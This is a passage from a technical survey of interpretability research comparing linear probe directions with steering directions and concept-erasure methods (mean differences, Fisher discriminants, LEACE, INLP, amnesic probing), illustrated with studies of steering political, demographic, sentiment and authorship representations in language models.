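This is a strong push. If an activation's length were spread evenly over its 4,096 dimensions, its component along any single direction would be about 1/64 (1.6%) of that length. Real activations are spread far less evenly, so the natural range along the party direction could be wider. Tam gives the gap between the parties as 1.94 standard deviations but doesn't express the push in the same units.

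Two of the three kinds of change she describes are a reversal of stance and a change of style and emphasis. In an example of the first, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive insurance when pushed to the left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right. In an example of the second, one completion described Bernie Sanders as "a champion of the working class" and the other as "the radical left".

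The third is invented sources. The model attributed the nightmare quotation to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, and gave an estimate of the tax increase. Other completions attributed statements to Barack Obama and Harry Reid. Tam could not find a source for these statements and considers them the most worrying result, because the model named real people and usually matched them to the correct political side.

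Tam calls the changes "systematic and predictable" but gives only examples, without reporting how many of the 150 prompts led to a reversal, a change of style or an invented quotation. The examples compare pushes to the left and right, and sometimes the removal of the direction, but include no unsteered completions. The steering strength also varies from one example to the next, so they don't form a dose-response curve. Tam reports no test with random directions.

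The examples are less consistent than her description. On repealing Obamacare, both pushes produced opposition to repeal, and the text from the push to the right cited three medical charities that were against it. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea supported mostly by Democrats, the push to the left produced a warning against adding them. The push to the right produced the phrase "a power grab by Trump" and an argument that a larger court would be constitutional. By this reading, only two of the five political examples in her main table clearly reverse in the expected direction.

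Five other prompts had no explicit political content. Asked where to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when pushed right. General disruption is unlikely to explain this difference. But when asked about the biggest challenge for young people, the model pushed right wrote about affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage, which isn't a typically Republican answer. Tam counts the answers about which car to buy as unaffected, though one recommends a Honda CR-V and the other lists a Tesla and a Prius. Without a scoring rule, it is hard to say which differences count.

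The model invented quotations when Tam strengthened the party direction, but it also invented a newspaper byline, with a date and time, when Tam removed the direction. This model may just tend to invent sources when it continues a political sentence. If so, the direction might influence whom it quotes but not whether it makes up a quotation. Comparing the rate of invented sources with and without the added direction would settle this.

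A simple test would be to have a judge read both completions for each of the 150 prompts, without knowing which way each was steered, and guess which one was steered toward the political right. Random guessing would give about 75 correct answers, and 88 or more would be significant at the 5% level. Including pairs steered along random directions would show how much of any success was specific to party.

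Tam's experiment shows, by example, that adding the party direction can change political text. It doesn't test Tam's conclusion that a model matches its output to the political leaning it infers in a user, because no prompt came from a user with a political leaning for the model to infer.

### Steering toward a stated group and toward "no information"

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, asked whether steering can correct a chatbot's stereotypes about its user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In some, the user first stated an age group, gender, race or socioeconomic status, then spent six rounds discussing foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypical of a different group. In others, the user discussed stereotypical items but never stated a group. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

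The researchers trained probes on the users' introductions, with one class for each group and another for "no information". To steer, they multiplied the weights for the chosen class by a factor N and added the result at several layers. They then asked questions that didn't mention the attribute but gave the model an opportunity to use it, such as a request for a story about the user, and counted the answers that mentioned only a particular group. Some of the results at the end of the conversation were:

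| Model | Group the user stated | Stereotypes in the conversation | Pushed toward | Group counted in the answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Male | Female | Male | Male | 46.4% | 81.4% |
| OLMo | Asian | Black | Asian | Asian | 37.9% | 98.9% |
| Llama | Hispanic | Black | Hispanic | Hispanic | 88.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma | None | Female | No information | Female | 40.1% | 34.6% |
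| Llama | None | Hispanic | No information | Hispanic | 34.3% | 42.0% |
| OLMo | None | Black | No information | Black | 32.5% | 43.8% |

Steering toward the stated group generally increased mentions of that group, often by a wide margin. It was less reliable in Llama, where mentions fell for Hispanic, teenage and non-binary users. Steering toward "no information" was meant to stop the model from acting on stereotypes when the user had not stated a group. It helped modestly for gender in Gemma, but otherwise it mostly had no effect or made the stereotyped group more common in the answers.

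One possible explanation is that adding "no information" doesn't reduce the model's existing representation of the attribute. Suppose one number in the activation represents "Hispanic" and another represents "no information", and a stereotypical conversation sets them to 3 and 0. Adding 5 to the second gives 3 and 5. A probe that picks the larger number now outputs "no information", but a later layer that uses the first number still receives a 3. The training data may also have contributed, because the "no information" class came from introductions that didn't mention the attribute. Its direction may therefore represent that the attribute wasn't stated, which was already true of these conversations.

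The successes may also have a simpler explanation. The score was based on keywords, so a direction that only makes words such as "he" and "man" more likely would score well, whether or not it changed what the model represents about the user. This can happen at high strength, as it did when Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Gemma for a story about a male user's favourite hobby and increased N step by step. At 200, the value they used for Gemma, the story was about a man called Michael in his garden. At 500, he was sitting in "his designated 'working son,'" and at the highest strength the text endlessly repeated phrases about a successful son.

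### Steering a model's view of who wrote a text

Whether the model itself wrote a text is also an implicit property of that text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that the model, shown one text at a time, distinguished its own writing from human writing with 52% to 66% accuracy, depending on the dataset. They then took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and computed a vector from the mean difference between its activations for its own texts and for human ones. To keep the answer format out of the vector, they removed its overlap with directions for "A" or "B", "yes" or "no", and pronouns.

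Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16 with a strength of 3 to 6 made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Changes at earlier layers had little effect or an unintended one, and very large changes produced nonsense. To check whether the vector just made the model more likely to agree, the researchers also used it on an unrelated yes-or-no task about recognizing people's names. At layer 16, adding the vector had no effect on this task, and subtracting it at high strength had a modest effect.

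The vector also changed what the model wrote in open-ended replies. Without steering, the model attributed a news report about election lawsuits to a journalist, but with a positive push it replied, "I think that I wrote this!" Asked for an example of an AI assistant, it normally described Amazon's Alexa, but with a positive push it invented an assistant called Samantha and said she would "assist me (a human)". In a multiple-choice question, it also claimed to be Optimus Prime, a humanoid robot. Ackerman and Panickssery give these replies as examples and don't count how often such replies occurred.

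Their best experiment added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the token where the model gives its answer. This "colouring" made the model more likely to say it had written the text, and subtracting the vector made it less likely. Colouring also worked when the model saw two texts and had to choose which one it had written. The answer there was "1" or "2", so making "yes" or "I" more likely couldn't explain the result. The vector must have affected the answer through what the model computed about the text.

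It is less clear what the vector represents. The texts with the highest readings were cheerful and supportive, and those with the lowest were hostile or highly technical, so the vector may partly measure whether a text sounds like a chatbot. The clean-up also left some of the answer format in the vector. When the options for the Roman numeral for one were "A) V" and "B) I", a moderate positive push made the model choose A, the wrong answer.

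Steering made the model claim to have written every text it saw, with a certainty that real texts rarely produce. Without steering, the model is right at most two thirds of the time and doesn't normally claim every text. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore also removed the vector, which reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. This result helps show whether the model relies on the vector, which the steering results can't do.

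### Limits in longer texts

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) has the clearest measurements of steering in free text. It reports steering thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers, usually with 250 articles per setting. The steering vectors were the mean differences in activations between positive and negative texts, computed from 100 pairs. The strengths ran from −5 to 5, where 1 equals that mean difference.

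Sentiment rose steadily with the strength of the push, and two different automatic measures agreed on this. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, was:

| Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Neutral prompt, no push | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |

Prompting for an optimistic summary gave 0.27, slightly more than a push of 1, and barely affected quality. In larger models, prompting and steering were about equally effective. Steering is therefore not an especially powerful way to control a summary, but it is useful for testing representations because it leaves the text unchanged.

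Other properties responded less smoothly. Focus on a chosen topic increased up to a strength of 2, then declined as the text degraded. Toxic language hardly appeared below a strength of 2, probably because of the models' safety training, and at that strength the text was already degrading. Steering for toxicity also made summaries more negative in sentiment, while steering for sentiment didn't make them more toxic. A researcher who measured only sentiment could therefore mistake a toxicity direction for a sentiment direction.

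Quality declined beyond a strength of 2. The models first invented facts that fit the added direction, such as good news that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the direction. Adding the sentiment direction led to more invented facts than adding the reading-level direction, and quality declined less in larger models at high strengths. Braun and colleagues also tried not adding the direction when the activation had already passed the average positive example. This reduced the decline in quality but weakened the effect.

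The first stage resembles Tam's invented quotations, which she takes as a sign that the party direction encodes what people on each side say and who says it. But if a strong push toward good news makes a model invent good news, a strong push toward a party may make it invent partisan sources for the same reason. Even her weakest push produced an invented quotation, so it would be worth checking whether a push within the natural range of tweets does too.

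### What a successful push establishes

A successful, well-controlled experiment shows that adding the direction can change the output, but there are at least two reasons it doesn't show that the model relies on that direction during normal generation.

The direction may contain something besides the property, like the topic of border security in the earlier example, and adding the direction can then affect the text entirely through that other component. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x for the author's party and y for an angry tone, and the score of the word "nightmare" depends only on tone, as 2y. If the Republican tweets in the training data were angrier, the fitted direction might be (0.8, 0.6). Adding 5 times this direction raises the word's score by 2·5·0.6 = 6, although changing the party alone would have no effect. Comparing with random directions doesn't rule this out, because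 most of them contain very little of the tone.

The push may also take the activations to values that no text produces. Suppose a later layer computes max(0, x − 5), but real texts only give x values between −1 and 1, so the layer always outputs zero. Adding 10 to x raises the layer's output to between 4 and 6, and this changes the model's output through a computation that the model never uses without the push.

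Smaller pushes help with the second problem. If a push no larger than the natural gap between two groups of texts changes the output about as much as switching between those texts does, the result is at least consistent with the model using the property in normal generation. Karvonen's experiment with random openings comes closest to this, because the opening lowers both the probe's skill estimate and the win rate, and the push raises the win rate again. But a position after 20 random moves is also unfamiliar and may be worse for the model's side, so the opening could have lowered the win rate in other ways.

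Adding the low-income direction made the chatbot say that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, but the model might never say this to someone whose messages merely suggest a low income. Testing this would require conversations with such users and a way to block or swap the model's representation of income while it answers them.

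## Why the direction that reads best is not the one that changes output most

Steering Karvonen's chess models worked better with a mean difference than with the skill probe's weights, and this is a common finding. A probe's weights specify how to combine the numbers in an activation to tell two groups of texts apart, while the mean difference is how much those numbers differ on average between the groups. The two directions are the same only in special cases, so steering along a probe's weights may change the output very little even if the model uses the property.

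### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against treating a classifier's weights as a map of where a brain signal occurs. They distinguish between a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern, which is how the signal appears in those measurements.

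One of their examples uses the same arithmetic as the earlier probe that cancelled noise with the weights (1, −1). The first sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0) because the signal reaches only the first sensor. Adding (1, −1) to the recordings would look like a change in the heartbeat as well as a stronger brain signal.

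The same thing happens in activations. Let Δ be the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the activations vary among texts of the same class and which numbers vary together. Along a direction w, the class averages are w·Δ apart, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the first large relative to the second, so it maximizes

J(w) = (w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

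Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σw = [(wᵀΣw) / (w·Δ)]·Δ

The fraction is just a number, and rescaling w doesn't change J, so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

The Fisher discriminant multiplies the difference between the class means by the inverse covariance. This reduces the weight on directions in which texts of the same class vary widely, which tilts the probe away from the mean difference. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction.

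Multiplying the Fisher discriminant by Σ gives back the mean difference. More generally, Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern for any single linear filter w is proportional to Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations. Each entry of Σₕw is the covariance of one activation number with the probe's score, so it is easy to compute for an already trained probe.

### A worked example

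Suppose that an activation has two numbers and the class averages differ by Δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The second number has the same average in both classes, but because it tends to rise and fall with the first, it can cancel some of the first number's variation. The formula gives

Σ⁻¹Δ = (1/0.36)·(1, −0.8)

so the best probe points along (1, −0.8). The class averages are still 1 apart along this direction, but the variance within a class falls from 1 to 1 − 2·0.8·0.8 + 0.8² = 0.36. The standard deviation is then 0.6, and the separation rises from 1 to about 1.67 standard deviations. For Gaussian classes, AUROC = Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88.

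Now suppose that the later layers use the sum of the two numbers. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises the sum by 1. Scaled to length 1, the probe direction is (0.78, −0.62), which raises the sum by only 0.16. A direction between the two falls in between on both measures:

| Direction | AUROC | Change in the sum from a push of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the mean difference | 0.76 | 1.00 |
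| (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| (1, −0.8), the best probe | 0.88 | 0.16 |

In the same model, an experiment that could detect only changes above 0.3 would show an effect along the mean difference but not along the probe direction.

The result depends on the later layers' weights, which AUROC does not measure. If those layers used the first number minus 0.8 times the second, the probe direction would have the larger effect, 1.28 compared with 1. For a push of fixed length, the most effective direction is always that of the later layers' weights. When they use the sum of the two numbers, that direction is (1, 1), which would give a change of 1.41.

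The mean difference has the advantage of being the average step from texts of one class to texts of the other. If the later layers respond linearly, adding it changes what they compute by as much as switching class does on average. But it also includes confounds, such as the topic of border security in the earlier example.

### Reading and steering along a family of directions

The most detailed measurements come from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. To find out where between the probe and the mean difference each role works best, they computed a family of directions,

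w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w_λ is the mean difference. Smaller values adjust more for the covariance. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the worked example τ is 1, and λ = τ gives the middle direction, (1, −0.4).

For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the gap between the log-likelihood of a true answer and that of the most likely false answer. For sentiment, the prompt was the first 24 words of a Yelp review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

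Like Luo and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at the same level of side effect, which they measured as the average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences. They allowed only a small divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 depending on the model and property. In the earlier example with two possible words, this is roughly like lowering the probability of "great" from 0.80 to 0.78 or 0.77.

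In all six combinations of model and property, the best probing direction was near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ, which is much closer to the mean difference. The next table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. The "chosen" direction is the one that steered best on half of the held-out data, and its effect is measured on the other half.

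| Property | Model | λ = τ | λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen direction | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

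For sentiment, the advantage of an intermediate direction depended on the text used to compute it. When Sadeghi and Becker computed directions from the first 120 words of each review, an intermediate direction had the largest effect, 27% to 56% more than the mean difference. But the steering acted on a much shorter prompt with a different ending. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The direction near the probe also became much weaker.

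Truthfulness in Gemma is an exception. With matched texts, the direction at λ = τ steered better than the mean difference, mainly because dropping an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. So the mean difference is not always the safer choice, although even here the best steering direction was closer to it than the best probing direction was.

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the original comparison at ten layers of each model, using six directions. For reading and for steering, they found the range of directions within one standard error of the best. The steering range lay further toward the mean difference than the reading range, allowing some overlap, in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The result therefore isn't specific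 to one layer, but the 60 combinations aren't independent confirmations because they share three models and two sets of texts.

Most of the pattern follows if only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the output. The effect is then proportional to the strength of the push times its cosine with the mean difference. Near the probe, that cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. These predictions correlated with the measured effects along the family at 0.91 to 1.00, though they were consistently too low for Gemma.

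Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, but adding it still changed the output in the expected direction. Discarding directions with poor AUROCs would therefore have ruled out one that affects the output.

Researchers also have to convert the two kinds of direction differently when transferring them between models. If a matrix M converts model A's activations into model B's, a push δ becomes Mδ. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so it must be multiplied by the transpose of the matrix that converts B's activations into A's. With these conversions, probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. Probes converted into Gemma with the wrong matrix lost nearly all of their performance.

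How much less the probe direction changes output than the mean difference does depends on the property. In a third test, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward answering "I don't know" to trivia questions. On questions where the models were uncertain, the probe direction increased such answers nearly as much as the mean difference did in Qwen and Gemma. None of the three properties concerns a text's author or user, and the directions were computed with the formula above, not taken from trained logistic probes. Applying the result to a party or gender probe is therefore an extrapolation, though the geometry behind it is general.

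### A theory that relates reading to steering

A researcher may also want a direction that changes one property without changing the others. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) work out what this requires at the model's last step, where h is the context's final vector, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

Jiang and colleagues treat gender as a single direction r shared by word pairs such as "king" and "queen". The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to the dot product of r with the model's hidden state h, so r is a reading direction for gender. Adding a vector s to h changes these log-odds in proportion to s·r. To shift the output toward "queen" without changing capitalization, s must have a positive dot product with the reading direction for gender and a dot product of zero with the one for capitalization.

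If the reading directions are (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for capitalization, adding (1, 0) raises the gender score by 1 and the capitalization score by 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) raises the gender score by 0.8 and leaves the capitalization score unchanged. The steering direction that changes only the gender score therefore differs from the gender reading direction unless the two reading directions are at right angles.

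Those angles depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix and every context vector by the inverse of its transpose leaves all probabilities the same but changes the angles. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which properties that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. If such properties are also uncorrelated across the vocabulary, one solution is

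⟨r, r′⟩ = rᵀC⁻¹r′

where C is the covariance of the token vectors. The steering vector is then s = C⁻¹r.

Multiplying by the inverse of C, the covariance of the token vectors, is consistent with Haufe and colleagues, who multiply a filter by the activation covariance Σₕ itself. A change of coordinates that stretches the token vectors in some direction has to shrink the context vectors there, so the inverse of C transforms in the same way as Σₕ.

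Park and colleagues tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B with word pairs for 27 concepts, and found a common direction for all but one. After "Long live the", the most likely next word was "king". As they added more of the gender steering vector, "queen" became the most likely and "king" dropped out of the top five. In tests on many such contexts, adding the vector did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king".

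Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last layer and, like Jiang and colleagues' theory, only concepts that can be identified from a single output word, so it gives no method for converting a party probe at layer 18 into a steering vector. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles Park and colleagues report appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. This weakens the evidence that their inner product captures meaning but doesn't affect the steering results.

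### Detection and steering across 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection and steering for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. *AxBench* used the best steering strength for each combination of method and concept.

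| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good detectors, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can be good for both detection and steering if it is trained for both. The trade-off in the worked example is therefore avoidable, at least in models with thousands of dimensions.

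The benchmark also included sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few features from a large dictionary. When Wu and colleagues selected features by how well they detected the concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They conclude that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering". *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders, but that ranking is a separate question from whether good detectors steer well.

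These concepts are mostly explicit in the text, as the score for word counts suggests. The training data are also flawed because GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones, so both the probes and the mean differences may partly separate one model's text from the other's.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with a mean difference works better when the differences between individual pairs of texts point in roughly the same direction as their average. A researcher can check this before steering by computing the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean.

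### Which parts of a probe affect the output

A probe's direction can combine components that the model uses with others that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated them with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation as a sum of features dᵢ with strengths fᵢ. The probe's score then becomes

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

so w·dᵢ measures how strongly the probe weights feature i. They applied this to a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The model read simple factual statements under an instruction to answer incorrectly, and replied "True" or "False".

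Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features twice, once by the probe's weight and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in each ranking included only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. Subtracting 16 shared features from the activations flipped 13% of the answers, and subtracting 54 flipped 27%. Subtracting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and subtracting random features flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only features shifted the probe's output nearly five times as much as the shared ones.

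Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the direction affects the output. Much of that effect seems to come from features that don't have the largest weights in the probe.

Some of the shared features' advantage comes from how the researchers selected them, since one criterion was how sensitive the output was to each feature. Selecting by sensitivity alone was not enough, because removing the 16 most sensitive features flipped only 5% of answers. The gap was also smaller on statements not used in the ranking, where removing shared features flipped 12% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. In one breakdown, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features biased the model toward "False" without making it more honest.

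This result comes from one model, one layer and one task, and the task directly tests the property the probe detects. A probe for political party in tweets might contain a larger share of components the model doesn't use, because the next word of a tweet often has little to do with party.

### What to do about a push that fails

A model may use a property even if a push along the probe's weights doesn't change the output, because the push may have gone mostly in directions that later layers ignore. Before drawing a conclusion, a researcher should repeat the experiment with the mean difference and a few directions between it and the probe's weights, scaling each push to produce the same side effect. The texts used to compute these directions should resemble the prompts to be steered. For a probe that is already trained, multiplying its weights by the covariance of the activations gives the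 pattern to try.

This affects how to read some earlier results. Tam steered with her probe's direction, which must differ from the mean difference because the mean difference was a much weaker detector. If steering really didn't change the answers about which car to buy, that is weak evidence that the model ignores party when it recommends cars. Neplenbroek and colleagues also used probe weights to steer toward "no information", which may be another reason the stereotypes mostly remained.

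If the mean difference changes the output but the probe direction does not, the next step is to find out whether the property itself or something correlated with it caused the change. If the property is political party, a researcher could recompute the mean difference from tweets in which both parties discuss the same topics equally often. If the effect then disappears, the first result probably came from topic.

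## Removing the property from the activations

Removing a direction tests whether the model's ordinary output depends on it, while adding the direction shows whether it can change the output. The two tests can give different results. In the earlier example of a layer that computes max(0, x − 5), adding 10 to x changed the output, but setting x to zero would not, because the layer already outputs zero for all real texts.

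The test should compare how much the output differs between texts before the removal with how much it differs afterward. For example, the word with probability 0.028 after author A's texts and 0.092 after author B's has a gap of 0.064. If removing the representation of the author moves both probabilities to about 0.06, the gap depended on that representation. If it moves them to 0.008 and 0.072, the removal has made the word less likely but left the gap at 0.064.

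### Projecting out one direction

The simplest removal, usually called ablation or projection, subtracts the activation's component along a direction w of length 1:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

If h = (4, 6) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the reading w·h is 7.2 and h′ is (−0.32, 0.24), whose reading is zero.

Zero isn't necessarily a neutral value. If Republican tweets have an average reading of 3 and Democratic ones an average of 1, a reading of zero is more Democratic than the average Democratic tweet. It is therefore safer to set the reading to the overall average m, which is 2 if both parties tweet equally often:

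h′ = h − (w·h − m)w

Projecting out a single direction can leave much of the property in the activations. In the worked example from the previous section, the class averages differed by Δ = (1, 0), the best probe pointed along (1, −0.8), and the later layers used the sum of the two numbers. After projecting out the probe's direction, the class averages still differ by (0.39, 0.49). The sum now differs by 0.88 between the classes instead of 1, so the later layers lose only 12% of the difference they were using. This may be one reason some text kept a partisan lean after Tam removed her party probe's direction.

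### Repeating the projection

*Null It Out* (2020) deals with such remainders by iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. The researcher trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until a new probe does no better than always naming the most common class. The complete removal is the product of all the projections:

h′ = Pₘ … P₁P₀h

For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. In the worked example, the second round removes the only dimension left, so every text then has the same activation. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the loss is less drastic, but *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that repeated projection gradually shrinks the activations toward zero.

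*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested a less compute-intensive way to remove gender from word vectors. Projecting out only the mean difference made gender about as hard for a linear classifier to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one well-chosen projection is enough. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. In logistic regression, for example, if training starts from zero weights and the best constant guess, the first step is proportional to the difference between the classes' average activations. If that difference is zero, the weights don't change, and because the problem is convex, the starting point is already the best solution.

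Many edits make the averages equal. The method that gives the paper its name, least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a property with two values, the paper's general formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)]Δ

where μ is the average activation and w is the best probe direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, scaled so that w·Δ = 1. LEACE measures the property with the probe direction but subtracts the mean difference. In the terms that Haufe and colleagues use, it reads with the filter and removes the pattern.

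In the worked example, projecting out the mean difference erases the first number completely. LEACE replaces it with the value that the second number predicts, which preserves everything about it that is unrelated to the class. With equally common classes, the three removals compare as follows:

| Removal | Class difference left in the sum | AUROC of a newly trained probe | Average squared change in h |
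|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Projecting out the probe direction | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Projecting out the mean difference | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a probe's AUROC can stay above 0.5 after LEACE, because LEACE's guarantee concerns averages and loss. Suppose one class has probe readings of −1, −1 and 2, and the other has three readings of 0. Both classes average zero, but if we pair each reading from one class with each from the other, the second class has the higher reading in two thirds of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

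### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to find which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94% of the time because the word itself was visible in this version of the test.

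| Property | Probe accuracy | Always naming the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
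| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removal, with a rank correlation of about 0.09. Removing phrase boundaries didn't hurt BERT's performance at all, although a probe could identify them accurately. However, six properties are very few for a correlation, and the removals differed greatly in size. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves hardly anything, whichever dimensions they are.

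The pattern of BERT's errors is more convincing evidence than the drop in its overall accuracy. In a second version of the test, which hid the word from BERT, removing the coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Where BERT had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final". A model that lacked part-of-speech information would make errors like these.

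Later work showed that these results depend heavily on the removal method. *LEACE* repeated the experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed only 17, had little effect before layer 8, and had its largest effect at layer 11. Some of the effect that INLP appeared to show for parts of speech therefore probably came from general damage to the activations.

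The same paper then removed part-of-speech information from every layer of newer models that write text from left to right. In LLaMA 7B, the average loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between activation values raised the loss to 3.24. That is worse than the 2.90 achieved by predicting from word frequencies alone, so using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

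### Removing sentiment

Tigges and colleagues tested removal on sentiment, which is closer to the properties discussed here. They had Pythia 2.8B, another openly available model, label one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative. They kept only reviews that it labelled correctly and that contained a comma, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing a single sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 62% (guessing would give about 50%) and reduced the logit difference by 71%. Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

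Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored information about the preceding words there. An experiment that removed sentiment only from words such as "great" would have left this information in place.

This is strong evidence that the model used the direction to label reviews, but weaker evidence about probes, because the researchers searched for the direction with the largest effect on the output. The prompt also ended with "Review Sentiment:", so the answer was the property itself, whereas a user who wants a film recommendation isn't asking the chatbot to state their age or race.

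### Removing a user's demographic cues

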